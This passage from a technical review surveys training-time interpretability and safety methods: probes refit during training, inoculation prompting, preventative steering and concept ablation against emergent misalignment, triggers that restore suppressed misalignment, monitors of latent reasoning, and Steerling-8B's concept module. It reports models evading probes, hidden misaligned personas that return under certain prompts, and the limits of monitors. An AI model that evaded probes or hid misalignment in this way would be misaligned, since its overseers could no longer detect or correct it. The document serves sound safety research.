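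His more specific worry is about probes that developers refit during training. He expected refitting to make training more effective, but also to produce models that are hard to probe, because it puts pressure on readability itself. The first prediction was right, but there is little evidence for the second so far. On the main test, training against refitted or repeatedly restarted probes lowered AUROC by at most 0.04, and training against a frozen group of 16 lowered it by almost as much (0.03). The largest drop on any dataset was for answers to the fine-tuning prompts, where Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.91 after training against a refitted group of 16. When the researchers restarted the probe from scratch after every update, some later layers became harder to read. The prediction is about what will eventually happen under continued pressure, so 50 updates test it only weakly, and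 a run of several thousand could end differently.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that many methods fail because they work against gradient descent. If the model needs a concept to fit the data and the developer blocks one direction that represents it, the model will eventually learn to represent the concept another way. Goodfire proposes that methods instead let the model learn some of the lessons in the data and not others. For example, a model could learn the mathematics in a text written in pirate-speak without learning to talk like a pirate.

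Wehner and Fritz's first experiment fits this principle well, since their penalty opposed data full of toxic comments and achieved very little. The frozen probes in the harmfulness experiments fit it less well, because the models evaded the probe even though no loss rewarded harmful answers. Nanda's version of the idea, that gradient descent takes the easiest route, explains both cases better. In the harmfulness experiments, shifting all the activations was easier than changing the answers. Refitting the probe prevented this, and so did reading a frozen copy. Developers therefore have to ask whether there is an easier way to satisfy the loss than the intended one, even when the data don't oppose it.

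Concept ablation and preventative steering, which alter activations during training instead of adding a loss, were among the methods that influenced Goodfire's approach.

Byrnes accepts Mowshowitz's objection for language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect any problematic thought. He defends only a design modelled on the human brain, in which beliefs and desires are separate and learn in different ways. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so in Byrnes's view the brain's reward system reads something from its beliefs. The reward then changes what people want but doesn't directly rewrite those beliefs, so no gradient pushes them to become unreadable.

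Byrnes's blanket rejection for language models seems too strong given the results with refitted probes, at least for short training runs on small models. His reason for trusting the brain-like design also applies in part to Prasad and colleagues' method, because the reward never changes the network that the probes read. But Byrnes adds that if the model happens to produce a deceptive action that the probe misses, the reward will reinforce it, and this applies to their method too. For hallucinations, the reinforced action could be a false correction worded in a way that the probe tends to score as accurate. Prasad and colleagues found that their model learned to be accurate more easily than it learned to fool the probe, and they acknowledge that more training could change this.

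Developers then have to decide which tools to hold back from training. Goodfire suggests training with faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, and saving slower, more powerful ones for testing the finished model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, and it concedes that the two sets of tools may share assumptions and so fail together. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post from March 2026, calls training on internals the most promising path to alignment but warns that some ways of doing it would ruin interpretability. In July, *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argued that the real danger is training on every reliable monitoring method at once. Goodfire had just opened a private test of Silico, a platform for training language models, and had used it to reproduce the probe-reward method.

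## Safety experiments with prompts or steering present only in training

A model often learns something useful and something harmful from the same fine-tuning data. A developer who can't separate the two can still add an instruction to the prompts or alter the model's activations during training, then remove the change when the model is deployed.

Both methods change which solution training reaches, without adding a term to the loss. If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the answer in the data and $s$ the added instruction, ordinary fine-tuning minimises $-\log p(y \mid x)$, while fine-tuning with the instruction minimises $-\log p(y \mid s, x)$. A model can fit the second loss perfectly whether it always shows the harmful trait or shows it only when $s$ is present. The training data don't distinguish between these solutions, so the outcome depends on which one is easier to reach from the starting weights.

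### Capitalized answers in Spanish

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate the method with a harmless example. They rewrote the answers to simple mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers learns both habits. To teach only the capitals, they kept the same answers and used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to tell the model that it always speaks Spanish. After training, they removed the prompt and asked the model unrelated questions.

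The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when a neutral system prompt asked it to be helpful and concise.

| Instruction during training | Answers in capitalized English | Answers in Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always speak in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The training data contained no examples of capitalized English or of Spanish with normal capitalization. Spanish and capitals separated less cleanly when the test prompt didn't ask for concise answers. In that case, the model trained with the Spanish instruction used capitalized English only 35% of the time. The instruction also made GPT-4.1 less likely to learn the capitals.

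Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the weights to produce it in general. Suppose the original model would start an answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 98% of the time with it. The loss for that choice is 4.6 nats without the instruction and 0.02 with it. The gradient on the model's score for Spanish is proportional to one minus the probability, so it starts out about 50 times smaller with the instruction. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so it doesn't reduce the pressure to learn them.

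A two-stage experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers. German spread to Bob when this second stage used a neutral prompt, but Bob kept speaking Spanish when it used the Alice prompt. The Alice prompt didn't prevent the spread when they skipped the first stage, so it worked only once the model associated it with German. A similar test with capitals gave weaker results for Alice, so the effect isn't reliable.

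### From languages to harmful behaviour

The main safety application is reducing emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. A model fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can start giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues produced this effect in GPT-4.1 with three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit a flawed grading rule, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow habits, which the instruction didn't describe.

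How well an instruction worked depended on its wording. An instruction about subtle errors in the model's code worked, but a closely matched one that didn't mention errors failed. Calling the assistant "malicious" worked much better than calling it "evil". One result doesn't fit the proposed mechanism. In an experiment where strings of numbers passed on a liking for owls, an instruction to hate owls prevented the transfer just as effectively as an instruction to love them, though an instruction to love birds didn't prevent it.

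Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently and published it under the same main title. They tested whether models still learned the useful part of flawed data in four settings:

- **Coding.** The training solutions passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of four inoculation prompts, Qwen-2-7B ended up writing more correct programs than before training, even though every training example cheated.
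- **Restaurant reviews.** Reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in training and tended to have low ones in testing. Telling Llama 3 8B about the pattern during training recovered most of the accuracy that it would otherwise have cost.
- **Sycophancy.** In the training data, users always proposed correct solutions to arithmetic problems and the model always agreed. Telling Gemma 2B to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct made it less likely to endorse wrong solutions later. Changing "behave" to "respond" removed most of the benefit.
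- **Toxicity.** The data were rude but persuasive online arguments. Four of five instructions to be rude made Qwen-2-7B's later answers less toxic than a safety instruction given only at test time did.

Instructions unrelated to the unwanted behaviour, such as one forbidding a particular programming language, did much worse. The benefit of inoculation seemed to shrink with longer training in two settings, perhaps because training gradually changes how the model interprets the instruction. Inoculation made two of six models more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour on request.

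*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested inoculation on three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Two had gone through alignment pretraining, which selects pretraining text to give a model better initial tendencies, and the third had been pretrained on unfiltered text. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% across the three models. The effect was the same to within three percentage points for both kinds of pretraining. That margin is wide for an effect of about seven points, but the final rates are so close that any interference between the two methods must be small.

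Simple prompts can fail when the bad behaviour is subtle. When models were fine-tuned on realistic attempts to cheat on programming tasks, including a general request to cheat during training left the resulting misalignment largely in place. A long prompt adapted from the instructions used to write the dataset did work. Developers who don't know exactly what is wrong with their data may not be able to write such a prompt.

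### Choosing an instruction before training

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple formula for predicting which instructions will work. Let $T_0$ be how strongly the original model shows a trait under a normal prompt, $T_s$ how strongly it shows the trait when given the instruction, and $T^*$ how strongly the training answers show it. If training with the instruction brings the model to $T^*$ while the instruction is present, the trait's level under a normal prompt afterwards is

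$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it.

Suppose the original model shows an unwanted trait in 10% of its answers, the training data show it in 90%, and $k = 0.8$. If an instruction raises the original model's rate to 80%, the finished model's rate will be 18%. If the instruction raised it to 90%, matching the data, there would be nothing left to learn and the finished model's rate would stay at 10%.

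The formula suggests choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted trait in the original model. Across the instructions that Wichers and colleagues tried, the strength of this effect correlated with success at between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. It did not predict success in the fifth, a Qwen base model that had never learned to follow instructions.

The instruction must also still let the model learn the useful trait. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini learned to be playful but not brief from answers that were both. But when the goal was to learn empathy without playfulness, an instruction to be playful blocked both, probably because playful answers tend to sound empathetic.

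### Adding a direction during training

Preventative steering applies the same idea to activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They computed a direction $v$ for a trait, such as sycophancy, by subtracting a model's average activations when it didn't show the trait from its average activations when it did. They added $\alpha v$, a multiple of this vector, to the residual stream at one layer during fine-tuning and left it out afterwards. They tested this on two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using data that would otherwise have made them malicious, sycophantic or prone to invent facts. Steering during training limited these changes while mostly preserving the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Steering against the trait in the finished model also reduced it but lowered those scores more.

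The strength of the steering vector matters, as does the strength of an instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used preventative steering as a baseline, adding the vector at every token, and got better results with $\alpha = 5$ than with $\alpha = 1$.

A 2026 comparison of the two methods found that steering reduced sycophancy in Gemma 2B more than an instruction did, without making its arithmetic worse. Both methods eliminated emergent misalignment in two other settings, but these results are weak evidence about which is better, because the rates without either method were only 2.6% and 1.4% and the test used just eight questions. Steering was also more flexible. Subtracting the vector for Spanish during training made a model learn more Spanish, while an instruction not to speak Spanish did not.

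### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025), does the opposite of preventative steering. The developer looks for directions that represent an unwanted concept and deletes them from the activations during fine-tuning. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the operation is

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u$$

The later layers receive only $h'$, so moving $h$ along $u$ can't change the loss. The gradient that reaches the earlier layers through this point therefore has no component along $u$, and the model has to fit the data some other way. After training, the developer stops deleting the direction, and the model can use it again.

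Casademunt and colleagues found candidate directions with standard methods for decomposing activations, then identified the unwanted ones by reading the text that activated them. When the model was trained on insecure code, the method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the training task. They also applied it to two multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading pattern predicted the right answer during training.

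Steering results are stronger evidence about representations than a change in answers after adding an instruction, because the experimenters intervened on a particular direction and training came out differently. The direction therefore matters for what the model learns, although the finished model could still represent the trait in another way, as Goodfire warns can happen when a direction is blocked. Preventative steering avoids that problem because it supplies the concept instead of blocking it.

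### The behaviour can return

The two solutions described at the start of this section, showing the trait always or only with the instruction, don't establish what an inoculated model has learned. It may have barely learned the trait, or it may have learned to show it only in certain contexts. Standard tests omit the instruction, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested the inoculated models under a range of prompts. The models seemed safe with no system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking" or simply direct and honest. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so the effect came from the inoculated training.

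A second experiment used 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, each in an unusual format, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. A model trained on this mixture said it was Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine of ten models almost never claimed to be Hitler under normal prompts. When the instruction was restored, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also claimed to be Hitler when told "When roleplaying, be funny!" or when told never to adopt unexpected characters. After training with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behavior.

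Two changes to training weakened the triggers. When GPT-4.1 trained on wrong trivia answers it wrote itself under the instruction, restoring the instruction produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. With the self-written answers, prompts similar or opposite in meaning to the instruction produced no misaligned answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the corresponding rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included the reasoning that led to them. Part of this drop came from the format, because empty reasoning markers alone lowered the rate to 6.3%.

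These findings may help explain why inoculation worked well for Anthropic in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 75 to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment there, measured without the training instruction. Their own experiments only imitate parts of reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether triggers remain in models trained that way.

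### Any fixed prompt can have an effect

A model can also tie what it learns to a prompt that has nothing to do with the trait. Riché and nielsrolf call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026). They repeated seven earlier experiments with added controls, including training prompts that stated irrelevant facts about honey or the planet Venus. In several experiments, these prompts suppressed a significant part of the unwanted behaviour. Even switching from one neutral system prompt in training to another in testing reduced emergent misalignment.

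The formula from Wichers and colleagues shows why this is a problem. An irrelevant prompt leaves $T_s$ equal to $T_0$. In the earlier example, with $k = 0.8$, the unwanted trait would then reach 74% instead of 90%. If only 30% of the change carries over ($k = 0.3$), it would reach 34%, which looks like successful inoculation, but a useful trait that starts at 10% and appears in 90% of the training answers would also reach only 34%. Wichers and colleagues found $k$ close to 1 in a small test, but Riché and nielsrolf's results suggest that it can be much lower elsewhere.

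In their experiments too, fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed behaviour that the researchers wanted to keep. They still conclude that inoculation, when it works well, mostly has a real effect on the targeted trait. The capitalized Spanish case supports this, because both habits always appeared together with the same instruction, but the model mainly lost the one that the instruction described.

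The experiment on 6.9-billion-parameter models is also evidence against conditionalization as the whole explanation. Prompts that elicited the bad behaviour protected the models better than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If conditionalization were the whole explanation, the models should have shown the full effect of their training in that case.

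### Attempts to repair the method

If a fixed phrase causes the problem, one remedy is to vary it. Riché and nielsrolf replaced the single instruction with thousands of rephrasings. This usually brought back the useful trait, but often the harmful one too. For insecure code, rephrasing removed the protection entirely. Many rephrasings may make the instruction harder to use as a trigger, but they may also slow the model in learning that the instruction accounts for the trait.

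Another remedy is to show the model where the trait should be absent. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, point out that ordinary inoculation puts the same instruction on every example, so the data never show the useful trait without it. Their version, stratified inoculation, works as follows:

1. Use a classifier to find examples that almost certainly lack the harmful trait.
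2. Give these examples a variety of other prompts, including neutral ones, irrelevant ones and ones that say the opposite of the inoculation prompt.
3. Keep the inoculation prompt on all other examples, including uncertain ones.
4. Repeat the clean examples until they make up a larger share of training.

In five test settings, clean examples made up 5% of the data, and repeating them raised their share of training to 25%. When prompts didn't request the harmful trait, it then appeared about as rarely as in models trained only on clean data. The models also kept more of the useful trait. Harmful examples that the first step mistakenly puts in the clean group bring the harmful trait back, while clean examples that receive the inoculation prompt by mistake do little damage.

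The variety of the other prompts matters. *Don't Inoculate Everything* reports a later test with six settings, in which using a single neutral prompt on the clean examples helped on average but made unwanted poetic answers more common in one setting. Diverse prompts reduced them. With either kind of prompt, the original instruction still works as a trigger, by design.

Consistency training is meant to disable the trigger itself. Gautam, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026). They inoculated three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters against harmful advice and asked them roughly 200 questions without the inoculation instruction. They then trained each model to give the same answers with the instruction present. For models trained on dangerous sports advice, the share of misaligned answers with the instruction fell from 29–40% to almost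 zero. Training on 200 ordinary examples instead helped only partially.

The repair also worked on many prompts that weren't used in it. In the sports experiment, rephrased and indirect versions of the instruction produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time. But this training also teaches a model to ignore requests for bad advice, which the original model might have followed too. A lower rate therefore doesn't show that the repair removed something that inoculation had hidden.

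A third remedy is to use an instruction that users can't type. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English instruction with a new label that has no ordinary spelling. On dangerous sports advice, the trigger rate was at most 6% in all three models tested, and the models kept at least as much of the useful trait as with stratified inoculation. But an invented label doesn't always solve the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), one model's misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when a test prompt used the word "quarantine", which is close in meaning to the label. Scores on less familiar questions rose from 0.17 to 0.37.

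### What remains inside the model

Most of these experiments measured only what models wrote. An experiment from August 2026 also examined the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The experimenter compared the misaligned model's average activations at one layer with the original model's, which gave a direction for misalignment. This direction influenced the misaligned model's behaviour. Removing it cut the rate of harmful answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction of the same size cut the rate only to 21.1%.

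Ordinary fine-tuning produced 37.4% misaligned answers on questions unrelated to medicine. Fine-tuning with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction produced 3.6%, almost the same as the original model's 3.7%. Restoring the instruction moved the inoculated model's activations from 1.84 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the openly misaligned model and 1 is a model trained on correct medical advice. These scores are corrected for the instruction's usual effect on activations. With the instruction, the inoculated model's medical answers also became as close to the bad training advice as those of the openly misaligned model.

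Restoring the instruction thus brought back both the behaviour and much of its internal signature. However, the instruction alone could account for all of the broad misalignment that returned. On a set of eight questions, the inoculated model gave 36.8% misaligned answers with the instruction restored, while the original model gave 39.7% with the same instruction.

Irrelevant training prompts created a clearer trigger for misalignment. After training with statements such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all", the model was misaligned 0.4% of the time without a prompt and 22.6% of the time with one of the training prompts. The original model was misaligned 0.2% of the time with that prompt. Facts not used in training also triggered misalignment, including one about the number of keys on a piano, but an instruction to use complete sentences did not. If this holds more widely, replacing an honest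 description of the bad behaviour with an irrelevant prompt is dangerous, because companies often put facts such as the date in system prompts, and these could trigger misalignment.

Models can behave similarly even when their representations differ. The model trained on correct medical advice gave misaligned answers about as rarely as the original model, yet it had moved 61% of the way towards the misaligned model along the measured direction. Much of that direction must therefore reflect medical fine-tuning in general, so a shift along it doesn't prove that a model has become misaligned. Models can also behave similarly after different training. Under the malicious instruction, the original and inoculated models gave similar shares of misaligned answers, although only the inoculated model had trained on bad advice.

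A better test would restore the instruction, remove the direction from the activations of both the inoculated model and the original model, and compare the results. If the bad medical advice disappeared only in the inoculated model, the direction would be part of what training had made conditional on the instruction. The experiment covered only one base model and one dataset. An attempt to measure how much added misalignment each model could withstand failed because the models' answers became incoherent first.

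Activations may help developers find prompts that bring back suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that a prompt is more likely to do this when it produces activations similar to those produced by the inoculation prompt. Similar wording was a less complete predictor. A developer who kept the inoculation prompt could therefore search for other prompts that produce similar activations and test the model on them before releasing it.

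## Experiments that train models to be readable

Most of the safety experiments so far tried to change a model's behaviour and checked afterwards, if at all, whether its activations were still readable. Developers can also make readability the goal of training. Guide Labs, an interpretability company, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model that connects its predictions to about 33,000 named concepts. SIM-CoT applies the idea to models that reason without writing out their reasoning.

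### A written step for every hidden one

A model that reasons in text writes out its intermediate steps before the answer. This takes time but gives a monitor something to read. In latent reasoning, the model instead feeds the vector of last-layer activations at the current position back to itself as the next input. After a fixed number of these vectors, it writes the answer.

Coconut, an early method of this kind, gradually replaces the written steps in the training data with vectors and trains the model only on the remaining text. CODI trains the model to reach similar activations just before the answer whether it has reasoned in vectors or in text. Neither method specifies which step each vector should represent.

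Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, blame this gap for a failure in Coconut. On school mathematics problems, accuracy generally rose as the number of vectors increased from one to four. With five, training became unstable and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. The vectors in the failed model had become nearly identical, with an average distance of 4.2 between them, compared with 28.3 in a successful run with five vectors. Wei and colleagues translated the failed model's vectors into words from its vocabulary and found mostly numbers and almost no operators such as plus and minus.

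Their remedy is a second language model, the decoder, which they use only in training:

1. The main model reads the question $x$ and produces the vectors $z_1, \dots, z_K$.
2. The decoder receives one vector $z_k$, without the question, and has to write out step $k$ of a reference solution, $s_k$.
3. The main model writes the answer $a$.

The loss is

$$L = -\lambda_{\text{step}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\phi(s_k \mid z_k) - \lambda_{\text{ans}}\log p_\theta(a \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_K)$$

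where $\phi$ stands for the decoder's weights and $\theta$ for the main model's. This is the earlier trunk-and-heads loss with a whole language model as the auxiliary head, whose gradient reaches the main model through the vectors.

Adding the decoder to Coconut raised GPT-2's accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%. A GPT-2 that wrote out its steps scored 42.7% and used more than twice as many tokens. The average distance between the vectors rose to 32.8, and training stayed stable with eight vectors. Adding the decoder to CODI, which already has a teacher, raised GPT-2's accuracy only from 42.0% to 42.6%.

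Decoders larger than the main model lowered its score. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, CODI scored 52.7% alone, 56.1% with a decoder of the same size, 50.4% with a 3-billion-parameter decoder and 50.0% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger decoders' representations match the main model's poorly. Zhu and colleagues also had to keep their position head small, presumably so that it couldn't do the trunk's work. The same problem could explain why the larger decoders didn't help, but it explains less well why they did worse than CODI alone.

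### Does the decoder show what the model uses?

A developer can keep the decoder and reattach it later to read the vectors. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, about a harvest of 120 watermelons, the vectors decode to $0.3 \times 120 = 36$, then $120 - 36 = 84$, then $\frac{3}{4} \times 84 = 63$, and then $84 - 63 = 21$, which is the right answer. The examples are selected cases, and Wei and colleagues didn't alter a vector to see whether the answer changed. Like a probe's score, the decoder's text shows what a vector contains, but it doesn't establish that the model used the decoded steps to reach its answer.

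Readable steps can even appear without latent reasoning. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, translated the vectors of Coconut and CODI models into vocabulary words and compared them with controls. One control replaced the vectors with a fixed set of learned tokens, so it never fed its own activations back to itself. Correct intermediate results appeared more often in this control than in CODI. Aswal and colleagues didn't run these controls for SIM-CoT.

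*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested SIM-CoT more directly by adding strong random noise to the hidden reasoning just before the model answered. The tests used school mathematics and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures ("Every jompus is a terpus"). The table shows accuracy for 1-billion-parameter Llama models.

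| Method | Mathematics | Mathematics with noise | ProsQA | ProsQA with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT (added to CODI) | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| Reasoning in text | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

CODI and SIM-CoT are nearly a matched pair, although different teams trained some of the models. In mathematics, adding noise to the vectors hurt SIM-CoT much more than CODI, so the decoder loss probably made the answers depend more on the vectors. On ProsQA, SIM-CoT barely needed the vectors, so any reasoning that a decoder read from them would have described steps the answer didn't need.

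Noise is a crude test because it can stop a model from answering at all, as text reasoning showed on ProsQA when its accuracy fell far below the 50% that guessing would give. Failure to answer could also explain some of SIM-CoT's drop in mathematics.

In *SCIT*, Ding, Huang and Yang (2026) used a more precise intervention on two GPT-2 models, one trained with CODI and one with their own version of SIM-CoT. In one problem, Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue ones and gives away 2 red, which leaves 13 balls. In a second problem, 11 red balls remain after she gives some away. If an experimenter copies the right part of the model's memory from the second problem into the first, the model should add 11 red balls to 8 blue ones and answer 19.

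For each position in a text, attention stores keys, which later positions use to find it, and values, which are the content they retrieve. Copying the values stored during the hidden steps produced the expected answer almost every time. Copying only the keys, only the current vector or only the values from the last step had a much weaker effect. The model feeds each vector back as an input, so the vectors help create these values. But the decoder reads one vector at a time, and the intermediate result was spread over several stored steps. Ding and colleagues also replaced the stored values with those from an unrelated problem. This confirmed that CODI needs the stored values, but the effect on the SIM-CoT version was too weak to be sure.

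Decoded steps may be hardest to obtain when a model answers wrongly, which is when a monitor most needs them. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that when models needed their vectors and answered correctly, the reference steps could be decoded in up to 65 to 93% of cases. Without a reference solution, a verified chain of steps could be found for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

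### A test with planted hints

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether the decoder helps a monitor. They added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and asked monitors to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. Some models ignored hints, so the researchers first fine-tuned every model to use hints at varying rates. The table shows the monitors' AUROC on arithmetic problems from a dataset they had not trained on.

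| What the monitor read | CODI | SIM-CoT | Reasoning in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's written output | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Vectors translated into vocabulary words | 0.83 | 0.79 | – |
| Text from SIM-CoT's decoder | – | 0.74 | – |
| Activations at the answer | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CODI and SIM-CoT write out only the answer, yet a monitor that read the answer did slightly better than one that read the decoder's text. The probes did no better on SIM-CoT than on CODI, so the decoder loss didn't make reliance on hints easier to find in the activations either. On a question-answering task, the decoder produced little more than uninformative phrases that began with "People".

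In mathematics, hint use was often detectable in models that reasoned in text. When the hint had changed their answer, the answer contradicted their last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. SIM-CoT's decoder learns to reproduce correct solution steps, so its training never rewards it for revealing that the answer came from elsewhere. Ferreira and colleagues studied only one base model, with 1 billion parameters, and their fine-tuning may have made hint use easier or harder to detect than it would naturally be.

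Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning doesn't use the second network. In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a single model both to answer from its vectors and to translate them into text. The model can't see the original question while it translates, so the vectors must carry whatever the explanation needs. However, the answer and the explanation have separate losses, and neither penalises the model for pairing a correct explanation with a wrong answer. Using the same weights for both tasks doesn't guarantee that the model uses the same information for both.

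### Named concepts in Steerling-8B

A concept bottleneck, introduced by Koh and colleagues in 2020, puts the readable part between the input and the output. To identify a bird, for example, a network could first predict labelled properties such as the colour of its wings, then name the species from those properties alone. The properties have to cover everything that matters for the answer, which is hard for language.

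Steerling-8B relaxes this requirement. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs built it. The model is a diffusion language model with about 8 billion parameters. It learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

To create the labels, Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one. They merged the tags into a library of over 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to narrow techniques and writing styles. They then trained a smaller labelling system and ran it on more than a trillion tokens. The labels identify which concepts appear in a passage, but not at which words.

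A concept module sits between the trunk and the output layer. It splits the trunk's final activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \quad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i$$

Here $k_i$ is the predicted probability that named concept $i$ is present, and $K_i$ is a direction that the model learns for it. The part $\hat{u}$ has the same form but uses a much larger set of concepts without names, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Training combines four losses:

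- The language-modelling loss rewards correct predictions of masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the labels for each passage with the probability that a concept appears at least once in it, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{i,t})$, where $t$ runs over the masked tokens.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the labelled ones leave out.
- The independence loss discourages the unnamed concepts from repeating what the named ones contain.

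The reconstruction and independence losses update only the part of the module that handles unnamed concepts. The trunk learns from the language-modelling loss and the concept loss. During training, Guide Labs randomly removed $\varepsilon$ and sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels, so the language-modelling loss also pushed the model to make its predictions through the concepts.

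### What the module guarantees

The output layer is linear, so the score of any possible next token is the sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder. Madsen and colleagues stress that this breakdown is exact, but it would be exact for any concepts, because the remainder $\varepsilon$ is defined as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. Only training can make the separate contributions meaningful. Suppose a token's score is 10, with 6 from named concepts, 3 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder. A module with random weights might split the same score into 40, −25 and −5, which also add up to 10.

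As long as the whole remainder is kept, the output layer receives the same $h$ as it would without the module. A developer could therefore delete the module from the finished model and lose only the explanations, without changing any predictions. So although the module stays, the labels' effect on the trunk is comparable to that of a head discarded after training.

Guide Labs found that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the output in the 8-billion-parameter model. This figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person could understand. Each named concept makes certain words more likely, and Guide Labs also had a language model rate how well these words fit the concept's name and description. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, which is encouraging because none of the losses directly rewards such a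 match.

The concept loss is harder to interpret. It reached about 0.002 per concept, but nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given passage. If each passage contained ten concepts, a module that gave every concept the same probability of 10 in 33,000 would have a loss of 0.0028.

The evidence that the model uses its concepts covers only the last, linear step. Changing the strength of a concept while holding the other two parts fixed changes the output by exactly the amount that the breakdown predicts. This doesn't show how the trunk detects the concept, or that the direction for "sports" carries only information about sports. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge both limits, warning that a concept can carry hidden information, such as gender, and that their guarantee covers specified questions about the output, not every part of the network.

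### Readability at larger scales

Guide Labs tested whether concepts make a model weaker as it grows. It trained autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, on the same data and with compute that varied by a factor of about a thousand. The lowest loss each kind of model could reach with compute $C$ roughly followed $C^{\alpha}$.

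| Kind of model | $\alpha$ without concepts | $\alpha$ with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the difference as a small, fixed offset in the exponents rather than a penalty that grows with scale. A more negative exponent means the loss falls faster. For a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of −0.060 lowers the loss by 34% and −0.070 lowers it by 38%. But they don't conclude that concepts help. The library has a fixed size, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest models and 4% of Steerling-8B. This puts the small models at a disadvantage and makes the improvement with scale look steeper. The results are good evidence against a growing penalty within the tested range, but weak evidence about much larger models. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from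 the small models.

Readability improved with compute on all four of Guide Labs' measures, in both kinds of model. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and at separating named concepts from unnamed ones, while more training data mainly improved the match between concepts and words. Steerling-8B's scores were fairly close to predictions from the small models. The share of the output from concepts was 87.6%, compared with a predicted 91.5%, and the word-match score was 3.77, compared with a predicted 3.87. The separation between named and unnamed concepts was better than predicted.

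All four measures depend on the concept module, so Guide Labs could not compute them for the models without one. Larger models ordinarily represent more, which could explain part of the improvement. Fitting separate probes for the same concepts to the trunks of models with and without concept training would show how much the labels had added.

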